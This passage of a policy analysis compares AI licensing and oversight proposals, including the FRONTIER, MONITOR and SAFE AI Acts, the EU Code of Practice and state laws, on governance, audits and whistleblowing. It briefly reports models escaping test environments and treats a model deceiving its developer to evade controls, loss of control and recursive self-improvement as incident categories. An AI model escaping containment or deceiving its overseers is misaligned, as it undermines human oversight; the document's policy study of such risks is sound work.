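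The new approach focuses more on the safeguards around a system than on the applicant. An auditor might still examine the company, since a shutdown procedure is only useful if somebody has the authority to use it. But the auditor would decide how closely to examine it, unless the office set a standard. The office would at least check whether each audit was accurate and complete, so developers would gain less from hiring a lenient auditor than under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026.

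It is unclear whether the reputation factor survived. The Center's announcement does not mention it, but it is a short summary that omits most details of the permit process. Even without that factor, officials could favour some companies by judging their audits more leniently. The $1 billion exemption would reduce the danger to newcomers, because most of them would not need a permit.

Green-Lowe also wanted liability to influence how companies behaved after they got their permits. He argued that the government will never know everything a developer knows about its own risks, so the developer needs a financial reason to act on that knowledge. The 2025 version would let groups sue if an AI disaster caused them at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

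### What Gladstone AI and ControlAI would ask of licensees

Several other licensing plans appeared around the same time. The first was *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department. It argued that competition pushes frontier developers to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety and security. It proposed that the executive branch first impose interim safeguards on "advanced AI systems and their developers". Congress would then define criminal and civil liability for harm and create a permanent regulator with the power to make rules and issue licences.

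The regulator in the Gladstone plan has the same name as the one in the Center's 2024 bill. The Center stated in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) that its bill corresponded to this part of the plan, though the Center did not agree with every suggestion in Gladstone's 284-page report. According to the plan's executive summary, the regulator would work out the safeguards backwards from the government's emergency plans. For instance, officials might decide that they needed 18 months' warning before another group could train a model as capable as GPT-4, and set the rules to preserve that lead. The summary does not list what a developer would have to show to get a licence. Requirements derived this way are likely to concern computing power and security more than boards or culture, although the phrase "and their developers" could cover both.

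ControlAI, the advocacy group that published *A Narrow Path*, is more specific about what applicants should provide. In its brief for US lawmakers, it proposes requiring a licence to train models using more than 10^25 operations. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable risk. In a brief for other countries, ControlAI adds that the plans should match the commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul, so a developer that had made those commitments voluntarily would need to keep them to get its licence.

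Shutdown procedures and risk plans are organisational criteria. They overlap with 8(i) and 8(j) in the Center's bill, and less with 8(f). A panel using the Center's factors could reject a good shutdown plan because it doubted the company would follow it, whereas a regulator applying only the conditions ControlAI describes for a training licence would have to judge the plan itself.

ControlAI would also license cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were. A data centre at exactly that threshold would need about three years at full speed to train a model of 10^25 operations, so the rule would apply to operators well before they could train one quickly. A third licence would cover application developers.

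### What became of the Center and the bill

Neither version of the Center's bill became law. The 2024 draft had no congressional sponsors when the Center announced it, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). By July the Center was also promoting smaller measures. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) acknowledged that major legislation is hard to pass in an election year and asked for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection.

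The Center kept the full bill as a longer-term goal. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) page called the 2025 version "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, but also roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. Green-Lowe thought AI safety advocates had wasted Congress's alarm in the spring of 2023 because they had no concrete policy ready. He wanted a finished bill available in case a disaster made Congress willing to act. He also reported that three congressional offices had accepted the Center's edits to their own bills, but none of the three bills passed. The kinds of change he described included keeping safety officials financially independent.

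Green-Lowe wrote this in a 2025 fundraising appeal, warning that the Center for AI Policy would have to close within 30 days. The Center later announced that it had run out of funding and stopped most of its work. It kept a network for training young advocates and a free service for reviewing draft legislation, and it remained a legal entity that new donors could revive.

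## What do the approval and oversight bills in Congress require of the developer?

Members of Congress did not adopt the Center's model legislation, but some have written their own approval bills. In December 2024, five senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release for their potential to help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber attacks. Besides this model criterion, the bill included an organisational one, developers' cybersecurity. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025.

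Three more bills appeared in November and early December 2026, after a series of incidents in which models escaped from test environments. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks two of them, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, as the strongest and most comprehensive so far. The third is a revision of the FRONTIER Act by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws.

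### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three bills that Hashim and his co-authors describe as a full licensing regime. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

A power to block a model is weaker than a licence requirement, because the developer can launch if the regulator, perhaps for lack of staff, has not finished its review by the planned date. A developer that needed a licence would have to wait.

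The MONITOR licence covers the release of a model, so even a developer with an excellent record would need approval for its next one. Independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess developers or their models, would carry out the evaluations. They could consider only test results, or also how the company decided to release the model.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. They would evaluate risks, report them and ensure transparency, and he wanted a law requiring every company to have them. A monitor who works in the building might hear a tester object to a launch on the day it happens, whereas a verifier who visits twice a year would have to rely on someone having written the objection down.

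### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Beyer said they were still asking experts and safety leaders to comment on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would require developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more open about their work. Violations would bring civil penalties, and the government could use emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

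Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment, so testing would cover models that a developer's staff use for research before the public sees them. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This is close to a licence, but the Secretary would have to act to stop a release, whereas MONITOR would require developers to wait for permission.

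The evaluators' formal task is to test models, but people who work at a company every day also learn whether managers give testers enough time and whether bad results reach anyone senior. How well the bill works as a check on the organisation would depend on whether evaluators could report these observations as well as their test results.

One provision deals directly with how the company works. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could also require them to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing frontier models. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development.

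CAISI would have to decide what counts as meaningful. It might, for example, require an engineer to approve every change that an AI system makes to the training code. An engineer who had to approve 500 changes a day could sign off on each one but would provide very little oversight. A better rule would also cover how much time reviewers have, how much they understand, and whether they can refuse a change without damaging their careers. These conditions depend on the company's staffing and culture, which an evaluator who tested only the finished model would not examine.

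The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators working on a separate bill wanted a related measure, a duty of care for AI firms. Under either approach, a court would examine the company's conduct only after something had gone wrong.

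The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and his co-authors consider the delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

The sponsors' announcements and the news coverage do not establish whether SAFE or MONITOR includes requirements on boards, named officers, internal audit or whistleblowers. The full text of the original FRONTIER Act is available, and it covers some of these subjects in detail but omits others.

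### The draft behind the FRONTIER Act

FRONTIER began as part of a much larger proposal. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft was 269 pages long, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

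Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed independent verification organisations to audit developers. The industry group NetChoice objected that the audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets and private records (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). AI safety groups favoured the audits but disliked the draft's limits on state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of those limits.

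On 23 July Obernolte introduced the draft's part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, FRONTIER, with Trahan among five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The larger draft included whistleblower protections from another bipartisan bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). FRONTIER does not include those protections.

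The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.
- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

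Most of the organisational duties start at the second tier, which has a revenue test, so a company that has raised billions but sells nothing would escape them, however dangerous its research. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, another LessWrong post, pointed out this gap in the June draft and named Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence as a possible beneficiary. The draft required at least $50 million in revenue even for the lowest tier, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. FRONTIER narrows the gap by dropping the revenue test from the lowest tier, so a company without revenue would still have to report incidents and obey emergency orders.

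### Registration and ownership

Under the bill, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement resembles a licence but is a registration scheme, because the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, has no power to reject a statement on the grounds that the developer is incompetent or dishonest.

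The statement identifies the company, its offices, its owners and three points of contact. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A listed developer, or one with a listed parent, has to name only owners of 50 per cent or more, and many listed companies have no such owner. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. The listing would have moved it from the 5 per cent threshold to the 50 per cent threshold.

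A developer must renew its statement by the date of any material change, so the government would learn of some of the takeovers Gary Marcus warned about. Unlike the buyer of a nuclear plant, the buyer of an AI developer would not need anyone's consent.

The specific penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day. A company that has spent $1 billion in three years has averaged more than $900,000 a day, so the fine is about 1 per cent of its daily spending. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply, which would probably worry it more than the fine.

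### What the auditors examine

Under the bill, every large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover nine subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, how it uses the results to decide on a release, and how it protects model weights. It must also explain the "internal governance practices" that ensure people follow it, which the bill does not define. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for each subject, and could demand a board committee or an independent safety team, or ask for very little.

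FRONTIER then provides for two kinds of outside examination, and both cover the company's practices as well as its models.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation licensed by the Under Secretary |
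| Main question | Has the developer followed its own framework? | Are the framework, governance and risk controls good enough? |
| How often | Every year | A report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |

Independent verification addresses frameworks whose commitments are too weak. Suppose a framework lets the head of product approve every release alone. The compliance auditor would confirm that this person had approved each release, but the verifier could object that someone with sales targets should not decide alone.

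The compliance auditor must also write a detailed assessment of internal controls that covers the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. This is the closest FRONTIER comes to requiring a responsible executive. The word "empowerment" is useful because an auditor could ask whether the person has ever delayed a launch and what happened next. But the bill does not separately require the developer to appoint anyone, and it sets no qualifications. The developer's disclosure statement must name its owners and contacts, but not the executive responsible for safety.

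Nobody at the developer has to certify its work, although the lead auditor certifies the compliance report and the lead assessor certifies that the verification report is accurate and omits nothing material. The Graham–Warren platform bill would have required the chief executive and two other officers to certify compliance, and they could have been imprisoned for knowingly certifying falsely.

Both sets of examiners would have access to records, systems and staff. Access to staff matters for the harder points on the checklist, because minutes can show that a committee met but not whether its members felt free to disagree. To protect trade secrets, the bill lets developers impose security rules on examiners. In the yearly audit, these rules may require auditors to read documents on the premises and may limit note-taking. An auditor who could not copy anything would find it harder to prove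 a disputed finding later.

The bill also requires verifiers to hold an organisational licence. An applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan with its methods and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The verifier could later lose its licence for ignoring the plan, losing its independence or relying on obsolete methods. These requirements are roughly like those that nuclear law sets for the people who run reactors, but FRONTIER does not set them for developers' own leaders.

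Verifiers have a reason to be strict because they can lose their licences. If a model turns out to be unacceptably risky, the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of the verifier that verified it, unless the verifier shows that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act. A cautious verifier would therefore put every serious doubt in writing, including doubts about management. The developer still chooses and pays its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient, but the developer can't hire a verifier that simply certifies itself, as it could under Anthropic's leaked draft.

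### When the company and the verifier disagree

Suppose a verifier finds that safety staff see a model's final test results only after its launch date is fixed, and recommends giving staff the results a week earlier. The developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or will do in response. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the main findings and the opinion to the Under Secretary. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

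The developer could answer a recommendation by saying that it plans to change nothing. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or send the required reports, but no equivalent penalty for openly rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary's rules would cover circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase is in a list of rules for verifiers, the only bodies that would hold licences. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, and publicity might persuade the developer to accept the recommendation.

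A developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish a justification within 30 days. A company that had promised to consult a safety committee before each release could therefore drop the promise first and explain afterwards, as long as the revised framework still met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. The explanation would be public, and a verifier could criticise it, though smaller developers in the large tier would have no verifier.

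The verifier must judge risk controls acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard is demanding because the verifier has to consider everything relevant, including governance. It is also loose, because a developer that expected its model to cure diseases could argue for accepting more danger, and an inspector can't settle that argument from the company's files.

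The government could act directly only in an emergency. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this risk as specific dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days at a time. Anyone who wilfully violated either order could go to prison for up to ten years.

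The Secretary could issue these orders only after finding that a model posed an imminent risk. If all the members of a safety team resigned in protest, the Secretary could treat that as a warning but would still need to make that finding. The order could then reach further into the organisation, because it would have to describe the practices that created the danger and any corrective action that could end it. For instance, an order might allow a model to return only if the developer tightened control over who can copy its weights.

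The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* describes a separate proposal that would require a guaranteed ability to shut down AI systems.

### Incidents and the people who notice them

FRONTIER's most precise requirements are for incident reporting. A frontier developer must tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

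Critical incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The June draft had left deception out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Companies would have to look for this kind of incident, since they are unlikely to notice successful deception by chance.

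Large developers must also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. To write it, someone at the company has to collect information from teams that may have no other reason to share it.

From 2028, the Under Secretary would give Congress and the president a yearly report of anonymized, combined details about incidents. A developer could learn from the report that weight thefts were increasing, but it would learn less about how a particular theft happened, which it would need to know to prevent one.

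The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning the facts, which employees usually learn first. If a manager does not pass on an engineer's warning, the engineer can report the incident confidentially, as any member of the public can. However, the Under Secretary has to review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public. The bill also does not prohibit the company from dismissing the engineer.

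*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that one of them believed they were fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, FRONTIER as introduced would not have protected the three employees or given them a procedure for testing that claim.

Safety groups have not made whistleblower protection a condition of their support either. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders with their minimum demands for a federal law (ARI, 2026). They wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They cited whistleblower accounts as evidence of the danger, but listed whistleblower protection separately, among other measures that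 deserved attention. Audits depend on staff who are willing to talk, so leaving out this protection could weaken the audits that the groups demanded.

### The original FRONTIER Act against the checklist

| Point | What the bill requires | What it leaves open or omits |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | An audit of whether senior staff have the job and the power to carry out the framework, and three contacts for the government | No qualifications and no official approval of executives |
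| Board and reporting lines | Internal governance practices, under minimum requirements that the regulator would write | Nothing on directors or what they should hear |
| Risk programme and resources | A published framework on nine subjects, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing on how many staff or how much money safety work should get |
| Internal checks | A yearly outside assessment of internal controls | No duty to have an internal audit team |
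| Speaking up and incident learning | Reports within 72 hours, a plan for responding to incidents, and a confidential channel open to the public | No protection from retaliation |
| Record and culture | Current owners, and recent former owners of private companies | Nothing on culture, and no permission that depends on past conduct |

A regulator could change the second row the most without going back to Congress. "Governance" is broad enough to include a board, and the verifier must judge governance practices as well as policies. An official who cared about boards could therefore make them part of every assessment, and a successor could quietly remove them.

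The last row is stricter in practice than it looks, because published audits would gradually create a public record of each developer. Customers, investors and journalists could use this record. The Under Secretary could also consult it when a developer renewed its registration, but would have to accept the renewal regardless of what it showed.

### Trahan's revision

Trahan published her revised version in November 2026 without Obernolte, though she has said they are still talking. The original would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers over risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The revision makes the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed.

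It also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help. The danger would arise inside the company, possibly long before a release. This makes the developer's internal organisation more important, because a verifier assessing this risk would need to know how much of the research AI is doing, who reviews that work and who could stop it.

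Hashim et al. call the revision the least prescriptive of the three current bills, with no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on verification organisations and would let the government block dangerous models. Without a binding standard, verifiers would have to judge for themselves whether a company's precautions are adequate, so much would depend on the quality of the verifiers.

None of the bills is likely to pass in its present form. They lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress should be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Trahan and Schiff will be in the majority, and SAFE already has a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

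### The approvals the administration already applies

Hashim and his co-authors observe that MONITOR would in effect turn into law the Trump administration's current practice of approving frontier models before release, which has developed without a licensing statute. By late July 2026, following the June export controls on Anthropic's models, the White House was close to finishing a framework for reviewing models before public release. The framework was voluntary in name, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted doubts about whether it was voluntary in practice, about the review process and about which models it covered.

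The administration did not publish the finished framework, so outsiders could not check whether reviewers asked only about a model's capabilities or also about who at the company had decided to release it. Developers negotiating in private might learn what officials wanted, but newcomers could not prepare because they had no access to the criteria.

The original FRONTIER Act would have restricted this kind of improvised control. Under it, any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, and the developer could get a hearing and then go to court. Officials could still restrict a model on other grounds, so an administration that wanted to keep using export controls would have a reason to avoid describing its concern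 as an imminent catastrophic risk.

The administration has since turned to auditing. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, first met in October. It commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to set up ways of reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

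The task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and his co-authors reported the deadline on 4 December, less than four weeks before it. The original FRONTIER Act would have given a large developer at least a year after the bill became law to arrange its first compliance audit, and a very large developer a year after the first available verifier was licensed. The task force's timetable would put auditors in place much sooner, but would give developers less time to find people who are both qualified and independent.

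The hiring deadline leaves open what the auditors will do. An auditor hired to test one model for cyberattack skills would examine the product, while one hired to check whether a company follows its own safety framework would need to interview staff and read internal messages. FRONTIER sets terms that a developer wanting an easy audit would try to negotiate away. It bars auditors with a financial stake in the developer, forbids payment that depends on the result, and guarantees access to records and personnel.

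## Do laws without a licence say more about governance and culture?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail than the licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 on how a developer should organise its safety work. It covers which executives should monitor severe risks and which other jobs they must not hold. The Code does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. California, New York and Illinois also regulate frontier developers without requiring a licence, but their laws mostly let each developer choose its own arrangements and publish them.

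### Who does what under the EU Code

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

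Under Commitment 8, these companies must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The Code divides the work into four jobs and gives an allocation that is presumed to be good enough.

| Job | What it involves | Who does it in a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
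| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or product, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the process and checking it, including doing risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the process is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent, and outside help as appropriate |

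Making the head of product responsible for risk gives that responsibility to the person who controls the staff and the schedule, although that person usually wants to launch. If safety belonged only to a separate department, the head of product could treat a dangerous test result as somebody else's problem.

Suppose a new model gives alarming answers in a test on virus design. The head of research would have to deal with the danger, while the chief risk officer assessed how serious it was. If an internal auditor later discovered that the risk officer had received the result two weeks late, the auditor would tell the board committee. The company must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, but Commitment 8 does not give the risk officer a veto over that decision.

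A company may allocate the jobs differently if that suits its structure, but it then loses the presumption. This is a useful compromise between principles and detailed rules, because a new company can copy the arrangement in the table while an established one can defend its own. Smaller companies can give oversight to one board member instead of a committee.

The drafters borrowed much of this from other industries. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), written to help companies carry out Commitment 8, notes that internal audit is standard in listed companies and financial firms, some of which outsource it.

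Commitment 8 also covers resources, which most of the licensing proposals leave out. Senior management must check that the people with these jobs get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A testing team can't run thorough tests if the research team is using all the chips. The Code requires only that resources be "appropriate" to the risks, so a company and a regulator could still disagree about whether the company needs 20 testers or 200.

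### Seven signs of a healthy risk culture

Signatories must also promote "a healthy risk culture". The Code lists seven examples of indicators:

- Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and staff who assess risk have enough independence to do it without bias.
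- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person has reasonable grounds to believe.

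An outside inspector could collect evidence on several of these, for example by reading the survey results or by picking ten internal reports and finding out what happened to each. The evidence would still need careful interpretation. If 95 per cent of 1,000 employees feel comfortable raising concerns, the other 50 might include everyone who tests models for bioweapons risks. If a reporting channel receives no reports, there may be nothing wrong, or people may be afraid to use it.

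The indicators are also only examples, and the "and/or" in the list means that a company need not show all seven. The indicator on retaliation is a sign of good culture, not a separate prohibition, although EU whistleblower law applies independently. The drafting chairs thought the existing legal protections had gaps and asked the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, to open a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers. It has since done so, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

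The Code is firmer on learning from incidents. A company must investigate the causes of a serious incident, use what it learns in its risk assessments, and send the AI Office a root cause analysis. It must also report related patterns from its monitoring, which can include near misses.

### The Code's legal force and its signatories

The EU AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they sign the Code of Practice. Following the Code is one way to show that they have done so. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

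A company that signs gets simpler supervision because the Commission concentrates on whether it keeps to the Code. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. A company without an independent risk executive would therefore have to argue that it manages risk well enough without one.

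The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others do not make models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter has little effect on them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had not signed by late July 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, had complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

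Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce developers' duties under the Act. It can demand information, test models, require a company to reduce risks, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. A developer doesn't need approval before releasing a model, but it must finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market and normally give the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. The Office may let a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one.

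### What California, New York and Illinois require

California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She later signed an amendment that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its whistleblower rules start in 2027, and its framework and audit duties start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

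All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The amended New York law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists ten subjects that the framework must describe "in detail", including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, includes the same phrase but does not require detail. California's frameworks must also specify internal governance structures, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*.

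The phrase is much weaker than Commitment 8. It concerns whether the company will carry out its framework. The company decides who oversees that work, and could choose its board, its chief executive or a junior compliance manager.

California and Illinois are more specific about staff who speak up. California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting a substantial danger to public safety, or a violation of the law, to managers, the state attorney general or federal regulators. The definition is narrow, so an engineer who trains models and notices that colleagues skipped a safety test might not qualify, because managing risk is not part of the job.

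Illinois protects a similar group. In the Senate's version, large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has found and done. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. Directors who received these reports could not later claim that nobody had told them about the warnings. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so it would not guarantee that such warnings reached directors.

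Illinois is also the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer. In the Senate's version, the audit covers whether the developer has substantially met the framework requirements, and must assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The federal FRONTIER bill, introduced less than three weeks after Illinois enacted its law, uses the same phrase. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

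| Point | EU Code | New York's amended act | Illinois's act, as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | Executives who own the risk, and a separate one who monitors it | Contacts for the state | Contacts for the state, and an audit of whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework |
| Board and reporting lines | A board committee or independent body that oversees risk and receives assurance | Nothing on directors | Whistleblowers' reports shared with directors every quarter |
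| Risk programme and resources | A state-of-the-art framework, with staff, money, information and computing power | A published framework, with nothing on resources | A published framework, with nothing on resources |
| Internal checks | Internal audit or an equivalent | Internal governance practices that the developer chooses | The same, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Speaking up and incident learning | Reporting channels as a sign of good culture, and a root cause analysis after serious incidents | Incident reports within 72 hours | Incident reports within 72 hours, an anonymous channel and protection from retaliation |
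| Record and culture | Seven example indicators of culture | Ownership history, with nothing on culture | Ownership history, with nothing on culture |

### Publishing arrangements and having good ones

Suppose a developer's framework says: "The head of product approves each release after consulting the safety team." In New York, the company must publish that sentence, explain in enough detail how the consultation works, and follow the process it describes. If the head of product released a model without consulting anyone, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state could also act if the company misleadingly claimed that the head of product had consulted the safety team.

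If a company's framework only requires the head of product to consult the safety team before a release, the head of product could listen for ten minutes, ignore the advice and release the model without breaching the framework. The New York act does not require a good procedure for approving releases. An Illinois auditor would also report that the company had complied, although the assessment of internal controls might include criticism of how little power the safety team had.

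The EU Code would require more. The head of product could be responsible for the risk, but to benefit from the presumption the company would also need a separate executive to monitor the risk and an independent body to oversee the process. The framework itself must be "state of the art", which the Code defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The evaluation group METR (2025) quotes this definition in its guide to what a framework should contain. Because the definition includes governance, a company could fall short of it by keeping its governance arrangements unchanged while competitors improved theirs.

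The state laws also give companies a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to a full week of review by the safety team breaks its framework if the review lasts six days, whereas it would almost never break a commitment to "appropriate consultation". New York's requirement for detail should help, but only if officials challenge vague frameworks. A developer can also drop a promise and justify the change afterwards, as under the FRONTIER bill.

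Publication still has some value because investors, journalists and employees can compare companies' arrangements. A company that wrote down that its head of product decides alone would probably face awkward questions. The EU Code is weaker here because companies only have to publish summaries of their frameworks, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore know much about a developer's governance that the public does not.

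### Early evidence on how the rules work

When New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act, it acknowledged in its findings that the major developers voluntarily publish safety frameworks, but concluded that not all developers provide information that is "consistent and sufficient". The legislature used this to justify making disclosure compulsory, but it does not show that compulsory disclosure will be better.

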